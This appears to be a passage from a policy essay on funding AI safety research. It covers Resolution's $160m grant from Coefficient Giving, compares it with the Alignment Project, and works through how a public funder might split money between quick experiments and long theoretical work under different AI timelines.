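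The organisation plans to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, accepting that all of them could fail, and it uses AI heavily to speed them up. It argues that theory makes automation safer because a proof is precise enough for one model to write and another to check, which filters out false progress that an experiment might miss. But the hard part of mathematics is often choosing the right definitions, and Resolution concedes that models don't yet have the judgement of the best researchers. Irving and another founder, Jacob Pfau, co-wrote with Bowkis the paper that warns about undetected errors, so they are relying on automation despite knowing this risk.

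In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, and its chief executive called this its biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is fixed and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The fixed part includes a small budget for grants to other researchers.

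| | Resolution | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $160m for one organisation | About $36m for 60 projects |
| Time to decide | Six weeks from first conversation | About seven months from opening |
| Length | Not announced | Usually one year |
| Later money depends on | Hiring and computing needs | Milestone reports |
| Who can change the research | Resolution's own research directors | DSIT has to agree in writing, where it pays |
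| If an idea fails | Finding obstacles is one of the grant's aims | Formal review, possible partial refund |

The conditions on the $52 million are the part most worth copying. They depend on whether Resolution can use more money, not on whether its ideas work, so a team gains nothing by choosing an easy problem. A government could write the same conditions into a grant for a university group.

A public funder could not easily copy the rest, because officials who gave $160 million to one new organisation after six weeks, without a competition, would have trouble defending the decision to a parliamentary committee. The grant also concentrates risk, since one person leads the whole organisation and every approach relies on AI tools being good enough and honest enough to help. Giving each research director control over hiring and direction reduces this risk only partly.

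Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that it may worsen opportunities for such people. Public money is an obvious way to pay for their training.

### Two years, fifteen years, or no idea

If powerful AI is two years away, a public funder should extend the grants of teams that already have staff and results, because newcomers would spend much of that time learning the field. The funder should decide in weeks, pay small organisations in advance and let teams change plans without a new agreement. It should favour work that could change a decision soon, especially evidence that a method companies rely on will fail. A partial theoretical result could do that, but a new doctoral programme would produce its first graduates two years too late.

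If transformative AI is fifteen years away, doctoral students who start in 2027 will have about a decade to do research after they graduate. Five-year awards with a lenient first review make sense, and the funder has time for three rounds of them. The funder should leave most fixes for current models to the companies. It could also save some of its research budget, since AI agents are getting cheaper and a pound may buy more experiments later, but it can't postpone training people in the same way.

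A funder that cannot tell how much time is left has to weigh the risk that a long project finishes too late against the risk that a quick result stops working on later systems. In the earlier comparison, a five-year project needed a 14% chance of success to match five one-year projects with a 3% chance each. The table shows how the required chance changes with the probability that the world has five years left. The last column assumes that if it does have five years, half of the quick results fail on later systems.

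| Chance of having five years | Success rate a five-year project needs if quick results last | Needed if half of them go stale |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 7% |
| 75% | 19% | 12% |
| 50% | 28% | 21% |
| 25% | 57% | 50% |

At even odds, a five-year project needs two to three times the success rate it would need if time were guaranteed. Few exploratory projects could reach that, so an uncertain funder should not lock most of its money into fixed five-year plans. However, the table assumes that a late project produces nothing useful along the way and that the same question could be split into one-year pieces, and neither assumption holds for much theoretical work.

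The funder can avoid most of this problem by committing to people for longer than to projects. It could guarantee each researcher two years of funding and add a year at each annual check, as long as the work was honest and competent. Twenty researchers at £150,000 a year would cost £3 million annually, and the funder would never owe more than £6 million. The researchers could switch to urgent problems within days if AI advanced faster than expected, or carry on with their work if it slowed down. A treasury would have to let the fund commit money beyond the current budget year, as treasuries already do for building projects.

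Public funders should probably also put a larger share into slow work than their own forecasts would suggest. Companies already concentrate on the near term, and Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for powerful AI within a few years. An extra £10 million of public funding for urgent experiments would change little alongside more than a billion dollars of philanthropic money, but the same amount could support a sizeable group of theorists for several years.

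The right split will change, so the funder should review it every year against signs named in advance. One useful sign would be AI agents finding much better final answers on open-ended tasks, not just faster ones. The funder could then move money from people doing experiments to people checking them.
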